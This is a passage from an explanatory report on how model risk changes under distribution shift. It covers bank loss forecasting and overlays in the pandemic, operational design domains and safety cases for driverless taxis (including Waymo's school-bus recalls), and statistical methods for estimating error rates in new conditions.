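Canals-Cerdá separates errors in the economic forecast from errors in the model, which would remain even if the forecast were perfect. Suppose the card bank's economists expected unemployment to average 14% over the following year, but it averaged 8%, and the bank lost 2.5% of its card loans.

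| | Unemployment | Loss rate | Loss on $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the economists' forecast | 14% | 8% | $800 million |
| Model with actual unemployment | 8% | 5% | $500 million |
| Actual result | 8% | 2.5% | $250 million |

The loss forecast was $550 million too high. The economists' forecast caused $300 million of the error, the only part that better economic forecasting could have reduced. The model caused the other $250 million, because government aid had weakened the link between losing a job and missing a payment. This is concept shift, as defined in the first section, since the model has no input for government aid.

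*Adjusting loss forecasts for the impacts of government assistance and loan forbearance* defends the models by treating their predictions as an upper bound on the losses that could have occurred without help from governments and lenders. This may be right, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe 2020 without aid. The expectation of heavy losses also helped bring about the aid that prevented them. Canals-Cerdá notes that a crisis that looks severe can trigger more intervention, which makes the effect of aid difficult to measure.

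A Bank of England survey in August 2020 covered 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. Nine of them (around 35%) said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The survey did not measure how much accuracy the models lost. At the time, many loans from that spring had not had time to go bad, so some banks may not yet have known how their credit models were doing.

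### Could better models have coped?

Sengupta and Wheeler (2024), in *Credit card loss forecasting*, built models like those of large US banks, using account records from 2008 to 2018, and ran them on data from 2019 to 2021. Two changes significantly reduced the models' errors during the pandemic: adding economic measures beyond the labour market, and making the models respond to sustained changes instead of temporary swings. Neither made the models much less accurate for earlier years, including the Great Recession. But they chose these changes knowing what had gone wrong in 2020, so the improvement is weaker evidence of how the models would perform in a different kind of crisis.

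The card bank must also decide whether to include 2020 in its training data when it retrains the model. If it does, the model may learn that high unemployment does little harm and then badly underpredict losses in a recession without aid. If it doesn't, the bank discards its most recent evidence about borrowers. Canals-Cerdá describes an international review in which some banks excluded the pandemic data, while others used them and corrected the results by hand. His own tests on car loans suggest that it is better to include some data from the new conditions, at least for forecasting the rest of the same crisis.

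### Overlays: correcting the output by hand

An overlay is an adjustment that a bank makes to a model's output. In the card example, managers who expected generous aid might have subtracted $300 million from the $800 million forecast. The adjusted forecast of $500 million would still have been twice the actual loss, but the error would have fallen from $550 million to $250 million.

Banks used overlays heavily in the pandemic. Mazars' *Covid-19* (2021), an audit firm's review of European banks' annual reports, found that the average charge for expected loan losses in 2020 was 3.5 times that of 2019. Overlays made up an average of 27% of the 2020 charge. The adjustments did not all go in the same direction. Canals-Cerdá found that large US banks often declined to count the full benefit of government aid because they feared the aid was only delaying losses.

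Overlays can also be too small. The European Banking Authority's *Main takeaways from the IFRS 9 monitoring report* (2022) examines banks whose estimates of default risk had risen least during the pandemic. Many of their overlays changed the expected loss by less than 10%, and the authority doubted that this made up for how little the models had reacted.

Banks kept using these adjustments, known as overlays, after the emergency. The European Central Bank's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reviewed more than 50 banks and found that overlays still provided about a quarter of the reserves against performing loans, meaning loans that borrowers were broadly repaying. The share did not trend downward from 2020 to 2023.

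The ECB does not regard this as a failure. Banks lack the historical data to model new risks such as energy shortages or a trade war. Forcing these risks into a model anyway makes the model worse, but ignoring them is worse still. A trade war might bankrupt exporters while leaving national output unchanged, so a model that uses only national output would miss the bankruptcies. An analyst could instead identify the exporters among the bank's borrowers and add an overlay for their loans.

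Overlays also let managers set reserves at the level they want. The ECB found that banks with higher profits set aside more through overlays, while model-based reserves showed no such link. It interprets this as a sign of earnings management, in which a bank reserves more in good years so that it can report steadier profits. If profitable banks were simply making riskier loans, their model-based reserves would probably be larger too, unless the models missed those risks.

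A bank can guard against this by recording the figures with and without the overlay and comparing both with the eventual loss. SR 11-7 recommended a similar check whenever staff overrode a model. If the overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision. For the card bank, one successful overlay in a pandemic would prove little, but five in a row would suggest the managers know something the model should include.

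### What changed in 2026

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of SR 26-2 with the earlier guidance, lists what the agencies removed. SR 26-2 has no detailed discussion of overrides, early-warning measures or testing an adjusted model alongside the original, and it does not repeat the call for a yearly review. The agencies now expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion by Orrick's account, though it may still apply to a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models. The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, so banks must manage both under their general risk management.

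A bank no longer faces supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance in SR 26-2, though the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) limits this to non-compliance "alone". An examiner who finds that the card bank has not checked its model for three years would therefore need another reason to criticize the bank, such as reserves so low that they endanger it.

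There is a good case for the change. According to Orrick, industry feedback and recent OCC comments indicated that the old guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than intended, especially at small banks. A yearly review can waste effort on a stable model and come too late for one that fails in a month, as many did in 2020. SR 11-7 was in force at the time, and its greater detail did not prevent those failures. Banks could also shift time from documenting trivial models to monitoring important ones.

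It is less certain whether banks will do so. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (Bank of England, 2021) concluded that the pandemic had shown a need for more continuous monitoring and validation. SR 26-2 allows this but sets no minimum frequency, and banks can easily cut spending on monitoring in a good year. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that loss estimates can become too optimistic in good years. Reviewers inside banks may also lose some standing. Under SR 11-7, a reviewer could tell the card division that examiners would object to an unchecked model, but that argument is now weaker.

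The higher threshold matters most where small banks buy the same model. Bholat and colleagues found that smaller UK banks were relying more on outside suppliers during the pandemic, and warned that a shared model could spread the same error across the banking system. If 40 American banks with $10 billion each used one supplier's loss model, they would together hold $400 billion, but each would fall below the threshold. SR 26-2 encourages banks to consider aggregate risk among their own models, but a single bank cannot see how many others use the same model.

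## How do rules for cars and aircraft limit the conditions of use?

Unlike a bank, which cannot choose the economy in which its models run, a driverless taxi company can keep its cars parked when it snows. Under rules for automated vehicles, the developer states the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, called its **operational design domain**, and designs the vehicle to detect when it is leaving them and respond safely. The developer thus tries to keep the deployment distribution close to the one it tested.

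SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, defines levels of automation partly by a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. A Level 4 car drives itself without needing anyone ready to take over, but only within its domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending the idea to AI in general, because a system with no stated domain has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for "generic" vehicles.

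### A domain for a driverless taxi

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in one city. Part of their domain might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | Action at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Mapped streets in the city centre | The booking app refuses trips beyond them |
| Roads | Speed limits up to 45 mph, no freeways | The route planner avoids faster roads |
| Rain | Up to 10 mm an hour | The taxi lets its passenger out somewhere safe and parks |
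| Visibility | At least 100 metres | The taxi slows until it can stop within the distance it can see, then parks |
| Water on the road | None across the lane | The taxi stops before the water and turns back |
| Lane closures | Closures already on the map | The taxi stops before the cones and contacts a remote assistant |
| Sensors | All working | The taxi pulls over at the next safe place |

The company can enforce some of these boundaries without sensors. A map shows where the freeways are, so the route planner can avoid them before a trip begins. Flood water and new lane closures may not be on any map, so a learned model has to recognise them on the road, often in weather that makes them hard to see.

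Leaving the domain also takes time. If rainfall is rising by 1 mm an hour every minute and a taxi needs four minutes to find somewhere to park, it has to start looking when rainfall reaches 6 mm an hour to be off the road by the time it reaches 10 mm an hour. The company needs a lower limit for returning to service, such as 15 minutes below 5 mm an hour, or its taxis would stop and start with every shower.

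Engineers call the intended end state a minimal risk condition, which usually means a stop out of the way of traffic. Stopping can also do harm. A stopped driverless taxi can block a fire engine, and a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision in San Francisco in 2023.

### ISO 21448 and failures without a fault

A car can cause a crash inside its domain even when every part works as its designers intended. For example, low sun may wash out the red lights of a school bus. The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 (2022) covers failures that occur without a fault, under the heading "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers who follow it look for weaknesses in the design and the conditions that trigger them. In the school bus example, the weakness is a camera that works poorly in glare, and the trigger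 is the low sun.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four classes, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A school bus stops ahead on a cloudy day, and the taxi waits | Low sun hides the bus's lights, and engineers have seen the taxi drive on |
| **Unknown** | A bus has an unusual light pattern that nobody tested, and the taxi waits anyway | Some combination that nobody has thought of makes the taxi drive on |

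The unknown unsafe class is the most dangerous because nobody has taken precautions against it. Engineers shrink this class by turning unknown scenarios into known ones. They study past crashes and consider how each condition in the domain, such as low sun or heavy rain, would affect each sensor. They then try to reproduce the suspected problem in simulation or on a test track. If the taxi drives past the bus, they can improve the camera, add another sensor or exclude low sun from the domain, and then test again.

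Analysis can identify only the scenarios that people imagine, so the developer also drives on public roads and runs randomised simulations to look for others. The developer sets a limit on the remaining risk in advance and releases the vehicle when the evidence indicates that the risk is below that limit, which can take a very large number of test miles. After release, the developer adds further scenarios from field data.

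Suppose engineers find 40 new unsafe scenarios in the first 100,000 test miles, then 20, 10 and 5 in the next three stretches of the same length. The decline suggests that the set of unknown unsafe scenarios is shrinking, but only for places and seasons like those of the tests. Cars tested only in July, for example, would have met very few school buses. A software update can also make a safe scenario unsafe without anybody noticing, so results for one version may not hold for the next.

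### Building a safety case for a learned component

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. With conventional software, engineers can often argue from the design, because they wrote the rules the program follows. Khlaaf explains that this does not work for machine learning because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

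In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for this problem, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each of its six stages produces evidence and part of the argument. The steps below apply it to a hypothetical model that recognises school buses with active signals.

1. **Scoping.** The team starts from a requirement on the whole car, such as stopping for a school bus until its signals go off, and works out what the model must contribute. At 35 mph a car covers 15.6 metres a second. With gentle braking of 3 m/s², it needs 15.6² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 41 metres to stop, plus about 8 metres for half a second of processing. The model must therefore recognise the bus from at least 50 metres away.
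2. **Safety requirements for the model.** The team turns this into figures that it can test. One requirement covers performance, such as missing at most one bus in 10,000. Another covers robustness, so that the figure holds in rain, in low sun and when a truck hides half the bus.
3. **Data.** The team specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and explains any gaps. It would need buses from every school district in the domain, seen from side streets as well as from ahead and behind. It keeps separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
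4. **Learning.** The developers train the model and record why they chose its type and settings. They test it on the second dataset and return to earlier stages if it fails.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have not seen, and may add mathematical proofs where these are feasible.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the car and tests the two together. It also checks how the rest of the car copes when the model is wrong, and whether the assumptions about the operating conditions still hold.

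The second stage is easy to get wrong because errors on images of the same bus tend to occur together. Suppose the model misses the signals in 2% of images and processes five images before the car has to brake. If the errors were independent, it would miss the signals in all five about three times in a billion. But if the same glare affects all five, the true rate could be close to 2%. The requirement should therefore limit the miss rate per bus instead of per image.

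AMLAS leaves the company to decide how many missed buses are acceptable. It also covers only the learned component, so the company needs a wider safety case for the car.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, covers this wider case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer has to address each one or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor then reviews the argument. UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators to check the argument against evidence from the road. For example, if the safety case includes the claim that taxis wait for school buses, the company would count how often they do not. Too many such events would show that the claim is false, and the company would have to revisit the argument.

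ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI that the car industry's existing standards lack. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and explains how to derive safety requirements for an AI component, manage its datasets from specification to maintenance, and keep checking the component after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and with less agreement among its members.

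### The UN rules on automated driving

The first global rules for fully driverless vehicles also rely on a safety case. A UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted them on 24 June 2026, in two identical sets. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement that lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that provides no such mutual recognition and whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, UN officials expect the rules to enter into force in January 2027. *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (Vorano, 2026) reports that Canada voted in favour but still has to write domestic rules.

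Manufacturers will need an audited system for managing safety. They must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, set out their evidence in a safety case and monitor their vehicles after release, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The evidence has to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, notes that the rules set no single performance figure. The approving authority has to judge each argument on its merits, so a lot will depend on how well its staff understand machine learning.

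Experts are still discussing how to define a domain in practice. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance on the subject, and the first workshop on applying the rules took place on 15 October 2026. Even basic categories can be hard to settle. In May 2026, experts considered a proposal to count animals as "other road users", and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

### Machine learning in aircraft

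The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for machine learning in aviation. In March 2024 it published the second edition of its guidance, which covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them, but not systems that replace them. In November 2025 it proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI and accepted ways of meeting them. It took comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation. Neither proposal is binding until EASA adopts a final version. The work also connects aviation to the EU AI Act, which leaves most of the detail on aircraft to aviation law.

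EASA's guidance describes domains more precisely than the taxi table does. It separates the conditions for the whole system from those for the learned component, and the developer specifies the range of each input and, where relevant, how often different values occur. For example, the domain of a model that finds the runway in camera images during landing might include both daylight and dusk. If 95% of the training images show daylight and an airline flies mostly at dusk, every landing is within range, but the mix of conditions is very different from the training data. Under the guidance, the system should monitor its inputs for departures from both the range and the distribution, and alert the people using it.

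A pilot who gets such an alert can land without the model, but a driverless taxi company must design the fallback in advance.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has struggled with the rule that American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop sign extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its far side while students were getting off. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which opened an investigation in October, described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo said that the lights and stop sign were not visible to its car, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

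Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December 2025 and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo's own update had therefore caused a distribution shift inside the car by changing the inputs to an unchanged feature. The release came just as schools were reopening, so road tests over the summer had probably included few school buses.

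The remedy changed the priorities so that waiting for a bus with active signals came before getting out of its way. Waymo installed the remedy between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall. Waymo knew of 12 traffic tickets and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by then and asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on behalf of NHTSA, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, to ask whether it would stop. Waymo declined the district's request. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five incidents occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update.

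The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an event on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

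NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 with a review of 2,895 cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents came after Waymo said the remedy was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school bus ticket since March. Tickets are an incomplete measure, since they depend on a camera or a police officer seeing the car.

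### Would the domain definition have caught it?

On 12 January the weather was clear, the road was dry, it was daylight and the speed limit was 35 mph. The taxi in the earlier example would have been inside its domain by every measure in the table. A domain check would have raised no alarm, because the car failed under conditions that Waymo had approved. The car did, in effect, detect its own uncertainty, since it sent a request for help, but the fallback failed because a person gave the wrong answer.

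Waymo could still have limited the damage by narrowing the domain once it knew about the problem. Koopman, a safety engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo should have moved stopped school buses outside its domain until it had a proven remedy. It could have avoided scheduled bus stops at pick-up times, or treated every stopped school bus as though children were boarding. Koopman also doubts Waymo's explanation, because many videos show cars that never visibly slowed down. If he is right, the recall addressed only part of the problem.

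In a statement reported in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said in its defence that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. If the taxis stopped running at school times, some passengers would travel with human drivers instead, and more pedestrians might get hurt. This is a serious argument against stopping the whole fleet, but a much weaker one against avoiding a few streets for ten minutes. A good average can also hide a failure in one situation, as it did for the grid operator on cold evenings.

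Waymo compares less well on school-bus violations. Koopman counts 24 for about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with roughly one per 100 for other cars. Taxis drive further than private cars, so a comparison by distance is fairer. NHTSA estimates that Waymo's 2,000 cars drive two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each. If a private car covers 250 miles a week, the gap shrinks from twelvefold to threefold. Most of the 24 violations happened before the remedy was complete, so the comparison is weak evidence about Waymo's cars since then.

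Waymo acted differently in two later cases:

| Problem | Did Waymo narrow the domain? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, from September 2025 | No, it updated the software | More violations, and a new NHTSA review in November 2026 |
| Flooded roads, April 2026 | Yes, on the day of the incident | A recall in May, with the final remedy still in development |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | Yes, it restricted freeway driving | New incidents in October and November, and a ban in California |

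In the flood case, a car detected water that it could not cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads at risk. A company can narrow a domain within hours, but it needs evidence that the problem has gone before it can safely widen the domain again. In the freeway case, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records a similar restriction in June, but Waymo's cars were back on freeways by the autumn. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that they drove into closed lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November.

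California's Department of Motor Vehicles then narrowed the domain itself. From 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department added the restriction to Waymo's permit, and Waymo also paused freeway trips in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). NHTSA issues no such permits and relies mainly on investigations and recalls after a vehicle is on the road.

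### A list in human terms and a model that sees differently

People describe a domain in words such as "daylight" and "light rain", but a neural network responds to patterns of pixels, and some patterns that affect its accuracy may have no name. A taxi can therefore stay inside its domain while conditions change in ways that greatly affect the model's accuracy.

The overall error rate depends on the mix of cases, as with the patients' ages in the first section, and the mix can change while the domain stays fixed. Suppose a model misses 20% of school buses with a new pattern of flashing lights and 0.1% of the others. In testing, 2% of buses had the new lights, so the model missed 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5% overall. If the district then puts the new lights on half its buses, the error rate rises to about 10%. This is covariate shift, and it happens without a change to any entry in the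 taxi's domain. The example is invented, but light patterns were a real concern in Austin, where Waymo and the school district collected data on them together.

A longer list would help with features that somebody has identified. But ten conditions with four levels each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, which is too many to test. EASA's approach goes further because it requires developers to specify how often each condition occurs, so they would notice the refitted buses if light patterns were on the list. Developers can also compare new inputs with the training data using the model's internal features, which don't need names. This comparison could reveal an unfamiliar pattern, but it may also flag harmless changes.

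Sometimes the company can write a rule that makes the missing feature irrelevant. If a taxi waits for every stopped school bus, whatever its lights are doing, a new light pattern no longer matters. The model still has to recognise the bus, and taxis would sometimes wait behind an empty one, but children's safety justifies the small delay.

The objection is a good reason not to treat a domain as proof of safety within it. But domains should still be defined in terms people understand, so that others can check whether a company keeps to its limits. A police officer can see that a taxi is on a freeway, but could not enforce a permit condition about the internal features of a neural network.

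## How can risk under shift be estimated before deployment?

Restricting a system to stated conditions prevents some failures, but the developer still has to estimate how often it will fail under those conditions. Any estimate combines test results with an assumption about how actual use will differ from the test.

Suppose a company runs delivery robots on the pavements of one city and wants to expand to a second, colder one. Each robot uses a camera model to predict whether it is safe to cross a road. The company tested the model on 10,000 crossings in the first city. Judging by weather records, the second city gets five times as much snow.

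| Weather | Error rate | Share in the first city | Expected share in the second city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 90% | 86% |
| Rain | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Snow | 30% | 1% | 5% |

The company has decided to accept an average error rate of up to 2.5%.

### Weighting scenarios by their likelihood

Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, define risk as expected loss, as in the first section. The assessor lists the scenarios a model may meet, tests the model in each and calculates the average loss there, which the paper calls a **key risk indicator**. The overall risk is a weighted sum:

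risk = Σ αᵢρᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1,

where ρᵢ is the average loss in scenario i and αᵢ is the weight of that scenario, such as its likelihood. If every error counts as one unit of loss, the robots' risk is

first city: 0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.65%

second city: 0.86 × 1% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.81%.

The same model goes from well within the company's limit to above it. The increase is larger if errors in snow do more harm, for example because robots take longer to stop. If each error in snow counts three times, the loss per 100 crossings rises from 2.25 units to 5.81. Schwerdtner and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, where missing a pedestrian in the car's path is worse than missing one away from the road.

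Separate indicators also show where a model is weak. The paper's case study compared 20 image classifiers on pictures with changed brightness, artificial rain and fog, random noise, and deliberate attacks. Training with a different loss function made the classifiers much more resistant to attacks but barely changed their resistance to the other disturbances. An assessor who saw only the overall score could have mistaken this for a general improvement.

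The weights are this method's weak point. In the case study, Schwerdtner and colleagues averaged the indicators and left realistic losses and distributions to later work. Equal weights would put the robots' error rate at 12%, which is wrong for both cities. A scenario missing from the list gets no weight, however dangerous it is. The categories can also hide a change, since "snow" might mean a light dusting in the first city and a blizzard in the second.

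### Reweighting the test data

An assessor can also adjust the test results case by case, so that cases expected to become more common count for more. Each test case gets a weight equal to its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test data:

estimated risk = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

In the robot test, the model made 90 errors in clear weather, 45 in rain and 30 in snow. Snowy crossings get a weight of 5, rainy ones a weight of 1 and clear ones about 0.96. The weighted total is 86 + 45 + 150 = 281 errors in 10,000 crossings, or 2.81%.

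The result matches that of the scenario method because the weights use the same three kinds of weather. But reweighting also works when inputs do not fall into named categories. The company could collect unlabeled images from the second city and train another model to tell the two cities apart. If it used equal numbers of images from each city, and the model gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the second, that image's weight would be 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

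Reweighting by input assumes covariate shift, so it fails if the relation between input and correct answer changes. Reweighting by weather also assumes that the error rate within each kind of weather stays the same. If more reflective paving in the second city raises the error rate in rain to 10%, the true average error rate is 3.26%, but the estimate is still 2.81%.

The estimate is also less certain when it relies on rare cases. Only 100 of the test crossings were in snow, and each counts five times. With 30 errors in 100 crossings, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate in snow runs from 21% to 40%, so the second city's average could be anywhere from 2.4% to 3.3%. Testing 1,000 snowy crossings and finding 300 errors would narrow that range to between 2.7% and 3.0%. If the first city had no snow, the company would have to collect data elsewhere.

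Waymo uses reweighting to compare its driverless taxis with human drivers. Crash rates vary within a city, so the company weights the human crash rate in each area by the miles its own cars drive there. Crashes are also more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the available figures for human driving are annual averages. If its taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the human rate used for comparison is too low and the taxis look worse than they should, while a smaller share makes them look better.

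### Finding the worst subgroup

Both methods so far require a forecast of deployment conditions. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead ask how badly a model could perform on any subgroup above a chosen size. The assessor picks a set of attributes Z, such as weather or a patient's age, and a minimum share α of the test data. The worst-case risk is

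W(α) = the highest average of μ(Z) over all subgroups that make up at least a share α of the data,

where μ(Z) is the expected loss for cases with attributes Z. In practice, the assessor sorts the cases by expected loss and averages the worst share α. For the robots, the worst twentieth of the original conditions consists of all the snow, which is 1% of crossings, and enough rain to make up the other 4%:

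W(5%) = (1 × 30% + 4 × 5%) ÷ 5 = 10%.

This figure is also an upper limit for any new mix of weather in which no kind becomes more than 20 times as common as in the test, because 20 is 1 ÷ 5%. In the second city, no kind of weather becomes more than five times as common, so the company can use α = 20%, which gives a limit of 4.25%. The company would still have to justify the factor of five, but it would no longer need an exact forecast of the mix.

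The calculation can also start from an acceptable loss. Li and colleagues define a "certificate of robustness" as the smallest subgroup size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable, so a more robust model has a lower certificate. With a loss limit of 2.5%, the robots' certificate is 43%, which means the company can promise acceptable performance only for subgroups that make up at least 43% of the original crossings.

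Nobody observes the expected loss for a single case, only whether the model made an error. Sorting the crossings by their actual results would put all 165 errors into the worst 500 and give an error rate of 33%, largely because of bad luck. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model on part of the data to predict the loss from the attributes. They use the rest to calculate the worst-case average and correct for the second model's errors.

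The choice of attributes matters because a company can overlook a combination of them on which its model performs poorly. In data on the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues found that errors in predicted doses varied much more between groups defined by both age and race than between groups defined by either one alone. If the robot company records only the weather, it could miss a much higher error rate on snowy nights.

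Defining groups by more attributes makes each group smaller, and small groups give unreliable estimates. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) had this problem with subgroups of patients who had few recorded outcomes. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the smallest groups in most of the validation datasets had only two examples. The scores on these datasets were well above the final test results and sometimes led to the wrong model settings. A developer who tries many settings will eventually find one that classifies both examples correctly by chance.

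The method can also be too pessimistic. The 10% figure corresponds to a city with snow 20% of the time, rain the other 80% and no clear weather. But it isn't pessimistic enough about conditions missing from the test data, because it ignores them.

### Testing on sites, devices, people or periods left out of training

Developers often set aside a random part of their data for testing. If the data contain many similar cases, the model trains on near-copies of the test cases. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) reports a model for blood-cell images that scored 92.4% on randomly chosen validation images but 85.6% on the test set. The high validation score also caused the developers' software to stop training too early. With a different training method and a split that accounted for the structure of the data, the model scored 88.8% on the validation images and 89.2% on the test set.

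To avoid this problem, a developer can leave out a whole group g, such as a hospital, a type of camera or a year:

held-out risk for g = the average loss on g of a model trained on all the other groups.

The developer repeats this for each group and reports the average and the worst result. Suppose the robots' snowy images come from three storms. A random split puts images from the same storm, perhaps taken seconds apart, in both training and testing. If the company trains on two storms and tests on the third, it might find an error rate of 40% instead of 30%. The estimate for the second city would then rise from 2.81% to 3.31%.

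Held-out testing assumes that the next site or event will differ from the known ones about as much as they differ from one another, which is hard to judge from three storms in one city. It also tests only differences among the known groups, so testing across two hospitals with the same scanner can't show how a model will perform with a new one.

Assessors can learn more from an outside dataset by checking how performance changes as cases become less similar to the development data. According to *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), a sharp drop shows that the model is brittle and that its users will need a way to identify unfamiliar patients. Stable performance is encouraging, but the paper recommends confirming it on several varied groups of patients.

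### A test across phones, people and 34 months

*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of test on models that locate a person in a mine. Satellite navigation does not work underground, but minerals in the rock distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently from place to place, and an ordinary phone can measure the distortion.

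Two people carried three iPhones through a historic silver mine in Germany, and researchers trained neural networks to recognise the person's location from a short series of magnetic readings. Most of the 95 possible answers combined a stretch of about 25 metres with a walking direction. The researchers trained 112 model designs in three ways: with a random split, with one phone left out, and with both one person and the phone used for that person's test data left out.

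The researchers returned to the mine 34 months later with an iPhone model that had not been on sale during their first visit. The person whose recordings they had left out carried it. Only part of the mine was open, so only 42 of the models' 95 possible answers could be correct. Precision below is the share of a model's reports of a location that are correct, averaged over locations.

| Test data | Median precision of the 112 designs |
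|---|---|
| Random part of the same recordings | 99% |
| New phone | 80% |
| New phone and new person | 53% |
| Newer phone, new person, 34 months later | 34% (42 answers) |

Random guessing would score about 1% in the first three tests and 2.4% in the last, so the models worked far better than chance. But a developer who reported only the first figure would have badly misled a mine operator. The 99% was high largely because the researchers cut each recording into overlapping windows. Neighbouring windows could share more than 99% of their readings, and a random split put some in the training set and others in the test set.

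Part of the later decline came from moved location boundaries rather than changes in the magnetic field or the sensors. Someone had removed the markers that showed each location, and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions, so some answers counted as wrong only because a boundary had shifted. For the best type of input, precision fell from 66% to 42%, so real changes in the readings lowered it by at most about 23 percentage points.

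The random split was also a poor guide for choosing a design. Sixteen designs used only the strength of the magnetic field and failed almost completely in all three original tests. Among the other 96, rank on the random split had no clear relationship with rank on a new phone or person. Designs that did well with a new phone usually also did well with a new person (rank correlation 0.82).

Platte and colleagues also trained some designs many times, because training involves chance. One design collapsed in 34 of 77 runs, giving the same answer for every input, yet its average performance was still far above guessing. They therefore recommend judging a design by the weakest 5% of its runs instead of the average.

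Only two people took part in the study at each mine, and the final test consisted of two walks. The same pattern appeared in a former uranium mine, where the best model's precision fell from 99.9% on a random split to 83% with a new phone and 61% with a new person. The exact numbers may not hold for other sensors, but the order of the results probably will.

### Does accuracy in familiar conditions predict accuracy in new ones?

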